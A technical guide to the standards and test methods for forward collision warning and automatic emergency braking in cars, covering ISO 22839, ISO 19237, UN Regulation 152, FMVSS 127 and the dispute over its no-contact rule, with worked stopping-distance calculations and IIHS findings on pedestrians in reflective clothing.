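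Each test has seven runs, and the system passes if it succeeds in at least five without failing twice in a row. If runs are independent, a system that warns in time on only 80% of approaches has a 77% chance of passing the test. The test report should give the result of every run, because a pass can mean five, six or seven successes.

### Choosing the right vehicle

The discrimination tests use several vehicles or a harmless object. Standardland gives the sequence for the first two, though the full standard sets the gaps and speeds:

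- For vehicles at different distances, two target vehicles travel ahead at the same speed, slightly staggered so that the nearer one does not hide the other. The subject vehicle closes in until it gives a preliminary warning, then drops back until the warning stops. A few seconds later the nearer vehicle alone slows down, and the system must warn again.
- For vehicles in different lanes, the subject vehicle follows a target vehicle while another drives beside it. The vehicle in the next lane slows sharply and the subject vehicle passes it, which must not cause a warning. Then the target vehicle slows, which must.

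The lane test is more demanding because it checks first for false warnings and then for missed ones, so a system that always warned or never warned would fail.

In the overhead test, the car drives under an object that could cause a false warning, and passes if it gives none. The Chinese version puts the object 4.5 metres above the road, the clearance on China's Class IV highways. Seen from 98 metres away by a sensor half a metre above the ground, the object is only 2.3 degrees above horizontal, which makes the test hard for a radar that measures height poorly. The Chinese version also adds a stretch of road with houses, signs and shadows beside it. The shadows are useful for testing cameras, since a radar would not register them.

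### Early or late

Under the 2013 edition, warnings should come early enough to help the driver avoid a crash by braking alone, and the system should not add alerts that drivers find false or a nuisance. A nuisance warning, unlike a false one, concerns a real vehicle, but the driver has already noticed it and is dealing with it. Better sensors can reduce false warnings, but nuisance warnings result largely from the timing of the alerts.

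In the same approach to a stopped car at 27.8 metres per second, an attentive driver who plans to brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, starts braking 129 metres away. If the designer allows 2.5 seconds for the driver to react, the warning comes at 134 metres, so on every such approach the attentive driver gets a warning just before they would have braked anyway. If the designer allows 1.2 seconds, the warning comes at 98 metres, when the attentive driver is already slowing, but a driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react hits the stopped car at 75 km/h.

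Even with the later setting, the system needs to check whether the driver is already braking. Otherwise it would keep applying the formula with a full reaction time and warn the gently braking driver 35 metres from the stopped car, when nothing was wrong. The Chinese version lists conditions in which the system must suppress or delay a warning. The draft that Standardland summarises rules out a preliminary brake pulse while the driver is braking.

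A two-stage warning eases the conflict between warning drivers early and annoying them, because an early amber light is less annoying than an early alarm. But it relies more on the driver noticing a light, which a distracted driver is less likely to do.

Warnings based on the time gap could also conflict with adaptive cruise control (ACC). *Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2021) cites a test by Shinar and Schechtman of a system that lit a red lamp at a gap of 1.2 seconds or less and sounded a buzzer at 0.8. ISO allows ACC to follow at 0.8 seconds, so in a car with both systems, the buzzer could sound at a gap that ACC was maintaining. ISO 15623 allows the warning criteria to change while another system is braking the car, and a laboratory should test the two systems together.

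ISO's tests check for false warnings only in a few staged situations. A system that warns wrongly at one gantry in 20 has a 95% chance of passing a single test run under a gantry, yet it would give a commuter who drives under 20 gantries a day about one false warning a day. Nuisance warnings are even harder to test on a track, because whether a warning is a nuisance depends on what the driver had already seen. Measuring how often either type occurs requires ordinary drivers on ordinary roads, and video so that reviewers can judge each warning. To show with 95% confidence that false warnings occur less than once per 1,000 kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 3,000 kilometres without any.

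## Testing automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead (ISO 22839 and ISO 22733-1)

AEB is meant for the driver who does not respond to a warning in time. ISO 22839 sets minimum requirements for the system, so a car can pass or fail it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2022), or ISO 22733-1, gives a method for measuring how well a system performs but sets no pass mark. If a supplier says only that its car was tested to ISO 22733-1, the buyer still needs the test speeds and results.

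### Three types of system

ISO divides the system's response into three countermeasures. Collision warning alerts the driver, following ISO 15623. Speed reduction braking slows the car while the driver still has time to brake harder, change lanes or decide that there is no danger. Mitigation braking applies the brakes when a collision appears unavoidable. ISO 22839 allows three combinations:

| Type | Collision warning | Speed reduction braking | Mitigation braking |
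|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Type 1 system conforms without mitigation braking, so a purchase agreement should specify the type. In all three types, the driver must be able to brake harder than the system does.

### Deciding when to brake

The system continuously calculates what ISO calls a pre-collision urgency parameter, a number that rises as a collision becomes more urgent. Each countermeasure starts when this number reaches a threshold that the maker sets. ISO's definition allows several measures. The parameter could be based on time to collision (TTC), or it could be the required deceleration, which here means the constant braking that would just avoid contact, with no allowance for a driver's reaction.

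ISO 22839 also uses the enhanced time to collision (ETTC), which takes the target vehicle's braking into account. Solving the equation given earlier for time produces

ETTC = (√(*v*² + 2*ax*) − *v*)/*a*

where *x* is the distance, *v* the closing speed and *a* the closing acceleration. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front starts braking at half of gravity, or 4.9 metres per second squared. At that moment the closing speed is zero and TTC is undefined, but the enhanced time to collision is √(2 × 12/4.9) = 2.2 seconds. If the subject vehicle then brakes hard enough, the quantity under the root becomes negative. The equation has no solution, which means that the cars will not collide if both keep braking at the same rates.

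ISO bars light vehicles from starting mitigation braking at a "TTC or ETTC" above 3 seconds, but doesn't explain what applies when only one of them is above that limit. In this example, TTC stays above 3 seconds for the first 0.7 seconds. A system designed to wait until both values meet the limit couldn't start mitigation braking during that time, so the maker and the laboratory should agree on an interpretation before testing.

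### The minimum performance

A system must work from 30 km/h or lower up to at least 100 km/h, or the car's top speed if that is less. It must handle closing speeds from 4.2 to 20 metres per second (15 to 72 km/h). The braking requirements depend on the type of vehicle:

| Mitigation braking | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | At least 5.0 m/s² | At least 3.3 m/s² |
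| Speed reduction | At least 2.0 m/s, or 4.0 m/s for Type 3 | At least 1.0 m/s |
| Earliest start | 3.0 s before collision | 4.0 s before collision |

ISO uses the United Nations vehicle categories and puts all goods vehicles, including light ones, in the "heavy" group. A small delivery van therefore has to meet only the lower figures.

ISO does not require the system to avoid the crash, and it sets no limit on how late the braking may start. The system has to respond only if the target vehicle is offset sideways by no more than 20% of the subject vehicle's width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is 36 centimetres, so the system does not have to respond to a car parked half in the lane.

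The maker may also set a minimum speed, up to 4.2 metres per second, below which the system need not detect a vehicle ahead for the first time. The system must keep working if a vehicle it has already detected slows to a stop, but it need not react to one that was stationary from the start. Because ACC and forward collision warning have similar exemptions, a car could conform to all three standards and still hit the back of a stopped queue at full speed.

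### What the minimum achieves at 20 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped car, and its AEB responds. The energy of the impact is proportional to the square of the speed. If the braking cuts the speed by 2 metres per second, the car still hits at 65 km/h, with (18/20)² = 81% of the original energy, so the braking removes 19%. A Type 3 system that cuts the speed by 4 metres per second removes 36%, and the car still hits at 58 km/h.

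At 5 metres per second squared, these reductions take 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, so the car could start braking 7.6 or 14.4 metres from the stopped car and still meet the requirement. To avoid the crash at the same deceleration, it would have to start braking 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres away, at a TTC of 2 seconds. At 9 metres per second squared, roughly the most a dry road allows, it would have to start about 22 metres away, at a TTC of 1.1 seconds.

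The next table shows what happens if the car brakes at 9 metres per second squared but starts braking later. The calculation treats the brakes as reaching full force at once, although real brakes take time to do so.

| TTC when braking starts | Distance | Impact speed | Energy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 22 m | The car just stops in time | 100% |
| 0.9 s | 18 m | 31 km/h | 81% |
| 0.7 s | 14 m | 44 km/h | 63% |
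| 0.5 s | 10 m | 53 km/h | 45% |

Each extra metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, so a system that brakes too late to prevent a crash can still make it much less severe. This is a reasonable argument for a standard based on mitigation.

### Why earlier braking needs more certain perception

A system that starts braking 2 seconds before a predicted collision, rather than 1.1, does so with less evidence. In the 0.9 seconds between, a camera taking 30 images a second would provide 27 more, and the stopped car would look 1.8 times as wide by the end. Software that brakes later can use those images to check that the object isn't a shadow or a car in the next lane.

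The driver may also plan to steer around a stopped car. Moving 2 metres sideways at a firm 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so the driver can wait until that long before impact to start steering. The time needed to brake grows with speed. At 20 metres per second and full braking, the system has to act only 0.2 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer. At 100 km/h it has to start braking 1.5 seconds before impact, when the driver still has 0.6 seconds in which to begin steering, so it has to predict that the driver won't.

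Braking by mistake is also more dangerous if the braking is hard and long. Suppose another car is following 16 metres behind the subject vehicle, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. If AEB wrongly slows the subject vehicle by 2 metres per second and then releases the brakes, the follower has about 8 seconds before the gap closes. If AEB wrongly brakes the car to a stop at 9 metres per second squared, and the follower's driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes equally hard, the follower hits it at about 31 km/h. Designers of early systems therefore had good reason to brake late, and ISO's low minimum allowed them to do so.

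### Choosing what to brake for

ISO 22839 has five discrimination tests, and its full text gives the speeds and distances. They correspond to these requirements:

- With two vehicles ahead, the system must act on the one with the greater probability of collision, which may not be the nearer one. At 20 metres per second, a motorcycle 40 metres ahead doing 18 metres per second has a TTC of 20 seconds, while a lorry 60 metres ahead doing 5 has a TTC of 4 seconds.
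- With one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, the system must act on the one in its path. ISO tests this on a straight road and on a curve.
- A separate straight-road test deals with sideways offset.
- The system must not warn or brake because of an object more than 4.5 metres above the road.

A system that ignores all stationary objects will pass the overhead test, and the standard permits such a system. It would also ignore a stopped vehicle under the overhead structure. A laboratory can check for this by repeating the test with a stationary soft car below the structure, which requires the system to distinguish the car from the structure.

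### Measuring performance with ISO 22733-1

ISO 22733-1 has three test scenarios, all on a straight path with the car in line with a target vehicle ahead. The target is stationary, moving at a constant speed, or moving and then braking. The laboratory raises the test speed in steps specified in the standard's full text. It records the highest speed at which the car avoids the target, the impact speed when a collision first occurs, the average deceleration, and when the warning and braking begin.

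Both speeds matter, because performance can drop sharply. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking at a TTC of 0.93 seconds, decelerates at 9 metres per second squared and just avoids a stationary target. With the same TTC and deceleration at 70 km/h, it hits the target at about 26 km/h. A report that gave only the first result would not show this drop in performance.

An optional set of tests covers dynamic brake support, which adds braking force when the driver brakes too weakly. A robot has to press the pedal as a driver would. According to BSI, the standard includes a method for finding the pedal travel and force that produce a typical driver's emergency deceleration. BSI mentions report templates for the stationary and moving targets but none for the braking target, so a laboratory may have to write its own.

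A buyer can use the two standards together in a contract by requiring conformity with ISO 22839 and a specific result measured under ISO 22733-1, such as no contact with a stationary target at any speed up to 60 km/h. This fills the largest gap in ISO 22839 without requiring a new test.

### UN Regulation 152

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* governs the type approval of AEB in passenger cars and light vans, and took effect on 22 January 2020. For each test speed, it sets a maximum speed at which the car may hit the target, so it goes further than ISO 22839 but allows some collisions. A laboratory should take these limits from the series of amendments that applies to the car.

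UNECE has amended the regulation repeatedly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a supplement that revised the appendix on "robustness against false reaction" and added provisions for switching AEB off automatically, in force from 30 September 2021. The European Union's consolidated text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments up to the third supplement of the 02 series, which took effect in September 2023.

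Other countries can accept the UN rules in place of their own. The Australian Government (2021) treats the car-to-car requirements of the 01 series as equivalent to its national standard. An approval certificate is therefore useful outside the country that issued it if it names the series.

### The US rule, FMVSS 127

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It covers cars, vans and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded. The text in force, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, demands that the car does not touch the vehicle ahead in any of these tests:

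| Vehicle ahead | Test speed, no driver braking | Test speed, weak driver braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, from 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests in the last column, a robot starts braking about 1 second after the warning, but only hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (0.4 times gravity), so AEB has to supply the rest of the braking. NHTSA may choose any speed within the ranges, so a maker can't tune the system to a few known speeds. The rule also includes pedestrian tests.

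A car travelling at 80 km/h must start full braking at least 27 metres from a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. In the same situation, ISO 22839 would accept a system that reduces the car's speed by 2 metres per second or doesn't brake at all.

The test with a braking vehicle can be even harder. At 80 km/h, a distance of 12 metres is a time gap of 0.54 seconds, which is shorter than ISO allows ACC to keep. If the vehicle ahead immediately braked at 0.5 g, the subject vehicle would have to be braking at 9 metres per second squared within about 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. A system that waited for plain TTC to drop below 3 seconds would use up half of that time. This is the example used earlier for enhanced time to collision.

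NHTSA's rule also requires AEB to "operate" at up to 145 km/h, but none of its track tests goes above 100 km/h. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "operate", and it declined. At 130 km/h, the rule therefore requires automatic braking, but no test measures how much the braking slows the vehicle.

eCFR gives two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary soft cars 4.5 metres apart. AEB may not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver, so mild false braking is within the rule. There is no overhead test, because the test conditions exclude gantries and bridges.

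The rule is also stricter than ISO 22839 about fault warnings and off switches. ISO 22839 lets the manufacturer choose how to tell the driver about a failure, and it allows an off switch. NHTSA requires a warning light, even when the only problem is a blocked sensor, and forbids a control that turns AEB off, with a few exceptions.

### The dispute over "no contact"

In 2024, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified some details but kept the no-contact requirement.

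The Alliance argued that carmakers could not reliably meet the requirement. In NHTSA's 2023 research, no car avoided contact on every run. NHTSA answered that the best car had failed only three of five runs behind a braking vehicle, at impact speeds of about 5 km/h or less. Its maker had not designed it for the new rule, and it cost less than the average new car. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h against a stationary target. The share of vehicles that avoided contact on every run in those tests rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024. US law lets NHTSA set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology.

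These results are good evidence that carmakers were getting close to meeting the requirements. But they don't support NHTSA's statement that a tested vehicle "was able to meet" them, because a single contact is a failure under the rule.

#### Repeated runs

The carmakers also wanted NHTSA to allow some failures, for example by passing a car that succeeds in five of seven runs. The Alliance listed causes of variation such as asphalt age and brake wear. It said ambient conditions alone could change the stopping distance on a given surface by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. NHTSA replied that its ordinary brake standard allows repeated attempts because human drivers vary, whereas robots apply the brakes in AEB tests. It added that many of the listed conditions would stay the same between runs, so repeating the run would not help.

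The choice strongly affects which cars pass. If runs are independent, a car that avoids contact 90% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so in at least five runs out of seven, but only a 48% chance in all seven. NHTSA's rule is a better test of reliability. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA research in which the TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car braking from 80 km/h at 9 metres per second squared would only just stop in time, starting 0.15 seconds late makes it hit the target at about 28 km/h. To pass despite that variation, makers have to leave a margin by setting the system to brake earlier.

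#### False braking

Toyota and the Alliance said earlier braking would cause more false activations and therefore more rear-end crashes. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. NHTSA called these claims speculative, since no petitioner had data showing an increase, and said it could deal with faulty systems through recalls. But NHTSA had no data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same. It relied on an estimate that the benefits would be 17 to 21 times the costs.

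The carmakers are right that earlier braking makes the decision harder, other things being equal, but better sensors and software can let a system brake earlier and decide more accurately. Neither side showed which effect would be larger.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false braking. The change would probably do little to reduce it. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared from 80 km/h could begin braking only 0.43 metres, or 0.02 seconds, later, so the system would still have to decide at almost the same moment. The change would, however, allow some cars that narrowly fail to avoid contact to pass.

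NHTSA objected that even slow impacts injure people. It put the chance of a minor injury at 21.9% when one car hits another at a closing speed of 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Its figures for the slowest impacts are less reliable. They put the chance of serious injury at 0.4% at 1 mile per hour and 0.7% at 10 miles per hour, and NHTSA acknowledged that the low-speed data produced implausible results. The case against allowing any contact is much stronger for pedestrians.

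#### The position in late 2026

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most makers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date remains law until the agency issues a final rule. NHTSA said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results are consistent with the improvement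 IIHS found, since 70 km/h is well below the top of NHTSA's speed range.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group said the decision was hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

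The delay would affect how well AEB must work more than how many cars have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 makers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) that they sell in the United States. An American buyer can expect a new car to have AEB, but the system may not meet FMVSS 127.

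The proposal would keep the ban on contact, though NHTSA is inviting comments on whether manufacturers can comply with it. The agency is also asking for data that was missing in 2024 on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

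## Testing emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists (ISO 19237 and related standards)

A car that brakes for a soft dummy car may not brake for a person, so ISO has separate standards for pedestrians (ISO 19237) and cyclists (ISO 22078). Its test method for automatic emergency braking also has a part for pedestrians (ISO 22733-2). Lighting matters a great deal in these tests. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*).

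### Why people are harder to detect than vehicles

A person usually returns a much weaker radar echo than a car, because people are smaller and have no large metal surfaces. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. If a person's radar cross section is a hundredth of a car's, the person has to be about a third as far away to return an equally strong echo.

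Radar also has trouble telling a crossing pedestrian from a fixed object. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian 18 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side is walking towards its path at 5 km/h. The radar measures a closing speed only about 0.2 metres per second higher than for a lamp post at the same spot. The pedestrian's swinging arms and legs add small frequency shifts, but a radar needs fine resolution to use them.

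Recognition depends heavily on the camera. Cars have rigid outlines, with lamps and a number plate in predictable places, whereas a person's outline changes with every step and with a coat, a bag or an umbrella.

Pedestrians can also enter the car's path very late. If a car 1.8 metres wide is going to hit a walking pedestrian with the middle of its front, the pedestrian enters its path only 0.65 seconds before impact. A car that starts braking at that moment, at 9 metres per second squared, can stop in time only if it is travelling at 42 km/h or less. For a pedestrian running at 8 km/h, the limit is 26 km/h. At higher speeds the system has to brake before the pedestrian enters the path, which results in a false activation if the pedestrian then stops at the kerb.

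Parked vehicles can leave the system even less time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child running at 10 km/h comes into view from behind a van, 1 metre to the side of the car's path. The child reaches the middle of the path 0.7 seconds later. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to recognise the child, the car has just over 5 metres left to brake and hits the child at about 35 km/h.

### What ISO 19237 requires

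Standardland's *ISO 19237* (2017), a Czech summary of the first edition, gives many of the standard's values. The system can be off, inactive or active. It is active when the car's speed is within the operating range, which must start at 30 km/h or lower and extend to at least 60 km/h. A conforming system therefore need not respond to a pedestrian when the car is travelling at 20 km/h in a car park or 80 km/h on a country road.

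An active system has to determine each detected pedestrian's distance, direction and speed. It must warn the driver of a likely collision, and brake whether or not the driver is already braking. The driver can override it or brake harder at any time.

ISO 19237 divides systems into Type 1, which works in daylight, and Type 2, which also works at twilight and at night. A supplier can truthfully describe a daytime-only system as conforming to ISO 19237, so a purchase agreement should name the type.

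#### The daytime crossing test

Both types take the daytime test, which is run on a dry, high-grip track in more than 2,000 lux of ambient light. The subject vehicle travels at 30 km/h and the dummy crosses at 5 km/h. When the vehicle is 18 metres from the collision point, the dummy is 3 metres to the side of it, so without braking both would reach that point 2.16 seconds later.

A car that decelerates at 9 metres per second squared has to start braking 3.9 metres from the dummy, 0.46 seconds before the predicted impact, to stop in time. That leaves the system about 1.7 seconds to detect the dummy and predict its path.

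According to Standardland, a car passes for Type 2 if it either avoids the dummy or slows by at least 20 km/h and hits it at less than 10 km/h. The criteria for Type 1 are in the full text of the standard. Allowing contact at 10 km/h makes the test only slightly easier, because the car can start braking just 0.05 seconds later.

The only test speed in the summary is 30 km/h, although the system has to work up to at least 60 km/h. From 60 km/h, the car needs four times the distance to stop that it needs from 30 km/h, and it has to start braking before a walking pedestrian has entered its path. Injuries are also more likely to be severe at higher speeds. IIHS's *Pedestrians and bicyclists* puts the average risk of serious or fatal injury to a pedestrian at 18% for an impact at 20 mph (32 km/h) and 67% at 35 mph (56 km/h). A buyer should therefore ask for results at several speeds.

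#### The night test

A Type 2 system must also pass a test in less than 1 lux of ambient light, not counting street lamps or the car's headlights. The laboratory then adds street lamps, 4.5 to 12 metres high and 20 to 42 metres apart. The dummy's path appears to lie halfway between two lamps, where the light is usually weakest.

Before the runs, the laboratory measures illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, at set points around the dummy's path. The full text gives the required values in a table. Because the lamp layout can vary widely, the test report should give the height and spacing of the lamps as well as the readings.

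This test represents a lit street at night, so a system can qualify as Type 2 without being tested on an unlit road, where the driver depends most on headlights.

#### The October 2026 edition

The scope of the new edition of ISO 19237 is much shorter than that of the 2017 edition. It omits the description of the whole sequence from detecting a pedestrian to braking, and the statement that the document was not a collision avoidance standard but allowed manufacturers to build systems that avoid collisions.

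These cuts don't show whether the requirements are stricter or looser, since ISO may have moved the text elsewhere in the document. The draft that ISO (2025) opened to comment in Finland from September to November 2025 still had the old wording, so the change came late in the drafting. The new edition covers the same vehicles and systems as the 2017 edition. The speeds, lighting and pass criteria above come from the 2017 edition, so a laboratory should check them against the full text of the new one before testing.

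### Cyclists (ISO 22078)

The standard for cyclists is ISO 22078:2020, *Intelligent transport systems — Bicyclist detection and collision mitigation systems (BDCMS)*. ISO began a project to revise it in November 2025, but the 2020 edition remains current.

It has the same two types as ISO 19237, and two classes, one for light vehicles and one for heavy vehicles. The light class covers only passenger vehicles, and the definition of a heavy vehicle mentions a pneumatic braking system. On a strict reading, a delivery van with hydraulic brakes belongs to neither class, so the maker and the buyer should agree on how to treat it.

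The system must work at car speeds from 15 to 55 km/h and for cyclists riding at 10 to 20 km/h. Electric bicycles often go faster than 20 km/h. Once the system starts braking, it must continue even if the car slows below the system's minimum speed. A collision warning is optional, so the car may brake without warning the driver first.

ISO defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux, twilight as 3 to 400 lux and night-time as less than 1 lux. These definitions don't cover light levels between 1 and 3 lux or between 400 and 2,000 lux, so test reports should give the measured illuminance.

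The two test scenarios are a cyclist riding along the road and a cyclist crossing it. The crossing is harder for the sensors because a cyclist moves sideways much faster than a pedestrian. To stop for a cyclist crossing at 20 km/h, a car at 55 km/h has to start braking when the cyclist is still 4.7 metres to the side of the collision point. Seen from the front of the car, the cyclist is then 20 degrees from straight ahead. For a car at 15 km/h, the angle is 53 degrees, which a camera with a narrow field of view may not cover.

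ISO requires the system to recognise a hazard at any approach angle and for any size of cyclist, far more than two test scenarios can check. It also lists limitations, including fog, rain, snow, glare from behind the cyclist, concealment and "abnormal shapes of bicyclists", such as those caused by special clothing or large loads. Detecting a bicycle with a pedestrian beside it is optional. ISO 19237 counts someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, but software may have difficulty classifying the combined shape.

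### Measuring performance with ISO 22733-2

ISO 22733-2:2023, *Car to pedestrian*, is the second part of ISO's AEB test method. ISO published the first edition in November 2023. Like Part 1, it sets no pass mark, and its main measurements are the same.

ISO's final draft defines six scenarios. In each, a percentage gives the point across the car's width where the car would hit the dummy if it did not brake. The last column is an illustrative calculation based on a car 1.8 metres wide, a walking speed of 5 km/h and a running speed of 8 km/h. The full text sets the actual speeds.

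| Pedestrian | Movement | Impact point | Time in the car's path before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Walks in from the near side | 25% | 0.3 s |
| Adult | Walks in from the near side | 75% | 1.0 s |
| Adult | Runs in from the far side | 50% | 0.4 s |
| Child | Runs out from behind an obstruction on the near side | 50% | 0.4 s |
| Adult | Walks along the road, away from the car | 25% | Throughout |
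| Adult | Walks along the road, away from the car | 50% | Throughout |

Of the two near-side walking tests, the 25% version gives the system about a third as much time after the dummy enters the path. If a report lists only "adult crossing", readers can't tell which version was run.

In all six scenarios the car drives straight, so the method doesn't test a car that turns into a side road while someone is crossing it. The scope also allows an evaluator to use only some of the scenarios, so a buyer should check that the one with the hidden child was included.

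### Headlights and unlit roads

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes track tests in full darkness of eight small SUVs from eight makers, each tested with high beams and with low beams. Some systems did much better than others, but no type of technology gave better results than the rest, so a buyer can't judge night performance from a list of sensors.

The headlight setting can make a large difference to braking. In tests by Kidd and Spivey, a Honda CR-V approached a dummy dressed in black on an unlit track. It didn't slow at all with low beams, and slowed by 40% on average with high beams. A Mazda CX-5 slowed by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams. Many drivers use low beams in traffic, so a laboratory should test both settings and record which one the car used.

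ISO 19237's night test would probably not have exposed this weakness fully, because street lamps light the dummy. On a street lit to 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% with low beams, compared with 30% without street lighting.

### Reflective and high-visibility clothing

Kidd and Spivey work for IIHS, and their study mainly tested whether clothing and street lighting that help human drivers see pedestrians also help AEB. They used a 2023 CR-V, CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar.

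Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- a reflective running jacket with black trousers
- black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers.

The strips followed a pattern that helps people recognise human movement. Portable lights provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk, measured 1.5 metres above the ground; US guidance recommends 20 lux.

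The researchers tested every combination with low beams, and added high-beam runs with the black clothing and no street lighting. They repeated each test up to three times, stopping early if the car clearly braked fully or not at all. The cars hit the dummy in 99 of the 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in one run (2%).

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low beams:

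| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
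| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ISO 19237 allows an impact speed of 10 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h has to slow by more than 75% to get below that. The Honda and the Mazda each averaged a reduction that large in only one of their 12 conditions. The comparison is rough because ISO's published test speed is 30 km/h.

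Each average comes from six runs at most, so some differences, such as the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% as the street lighting increased, may be chance. The results for the strips are much stronger evidence, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any of those runs, from either side or in any light. At least one of those two cars had radar, so radar did not guarantee a response.

The overall collision rates depend on the mix of clothing and lighting the researchers chose, so they don't show how often these cars would hit people at night. The study also covered only three models.

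Kidd and Spivey couldn't establish why the strips had this effect. They suggest that the software may have detected the strips on black clothing as separate segments rather than as a whole person. Road workers usually wear strips on fluorescent orange or yellow, which might preserve the outline, but the study did not test that combination. The Forester's results show that a production car can brake for a pedestrian wearing the strips.

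ISO's tests would probably not have exposed the problem, because they use a dummy with a specified appearance. In IIHS's earlier night-time ratings, which used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, the Forester earned "superior" and the CR-V earned "advanced", one level lower. IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. Kidd and Spivey warn that a fixed dummy may encourage makers to design systems too narrowly for the test, and recommend that test organisations vary the clothing. A laboratory can easily do this by repeating the night runs with a reflective jacket and with reflective strips.

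Both makers replied in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse IIHS's "non-standard" testing closely to improve future models. Neither disputed the findings or promised a fix for cars already on the road. Honda is right that the testing was non-standard, but this shows a weakness in the standards, which a maker can meet without ever testing reflective clothing. Kidd told Streetsblog USA that pedestrians should keep wearing reflective clothing because it helps drivers see them.

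### Children, wheelchair users and skin tone

The dummy standard, ISO 19206-2, covers an adult and a child (ISO, 2018), so the hidden-child scenario in ISO 22733-2 can reveal whether a system detects children late, if the laboratory runs it. The published layout of ISO 19237's daytime test has no obstruction, so a pass is little evidence of how a system would respond to a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

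ISO 19206-2 doesn't cover wheelchair users, who sit lower than a standing adult, have no walking motion and have wheels that the software may mistake for part of a bicycle or pram. A car that never brakes for wheelchair users could still pass, so a laboratory has to add its own target to test for this. It also needs enough runs to detect an unreliable system. A system that brakes for wheelchair users only 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding in all of five runs, but only a 4% chance of succeeding in all of fourteen.

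Tests with one adult dummy and one child dummy cannot show whether a system detects people with darker skin less reliably. A laboratory could repeat the night tests with the dummy's face and hands in different skin tones, but real people also differ in hair, clothing and build. Testing the perception software on labelled images of many people, taken in similar light and at similar distances, would show any difference in detection more clearly.

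## Testing curve speed warnings and speed limit alerts (ISO 11067 and the EU rules)

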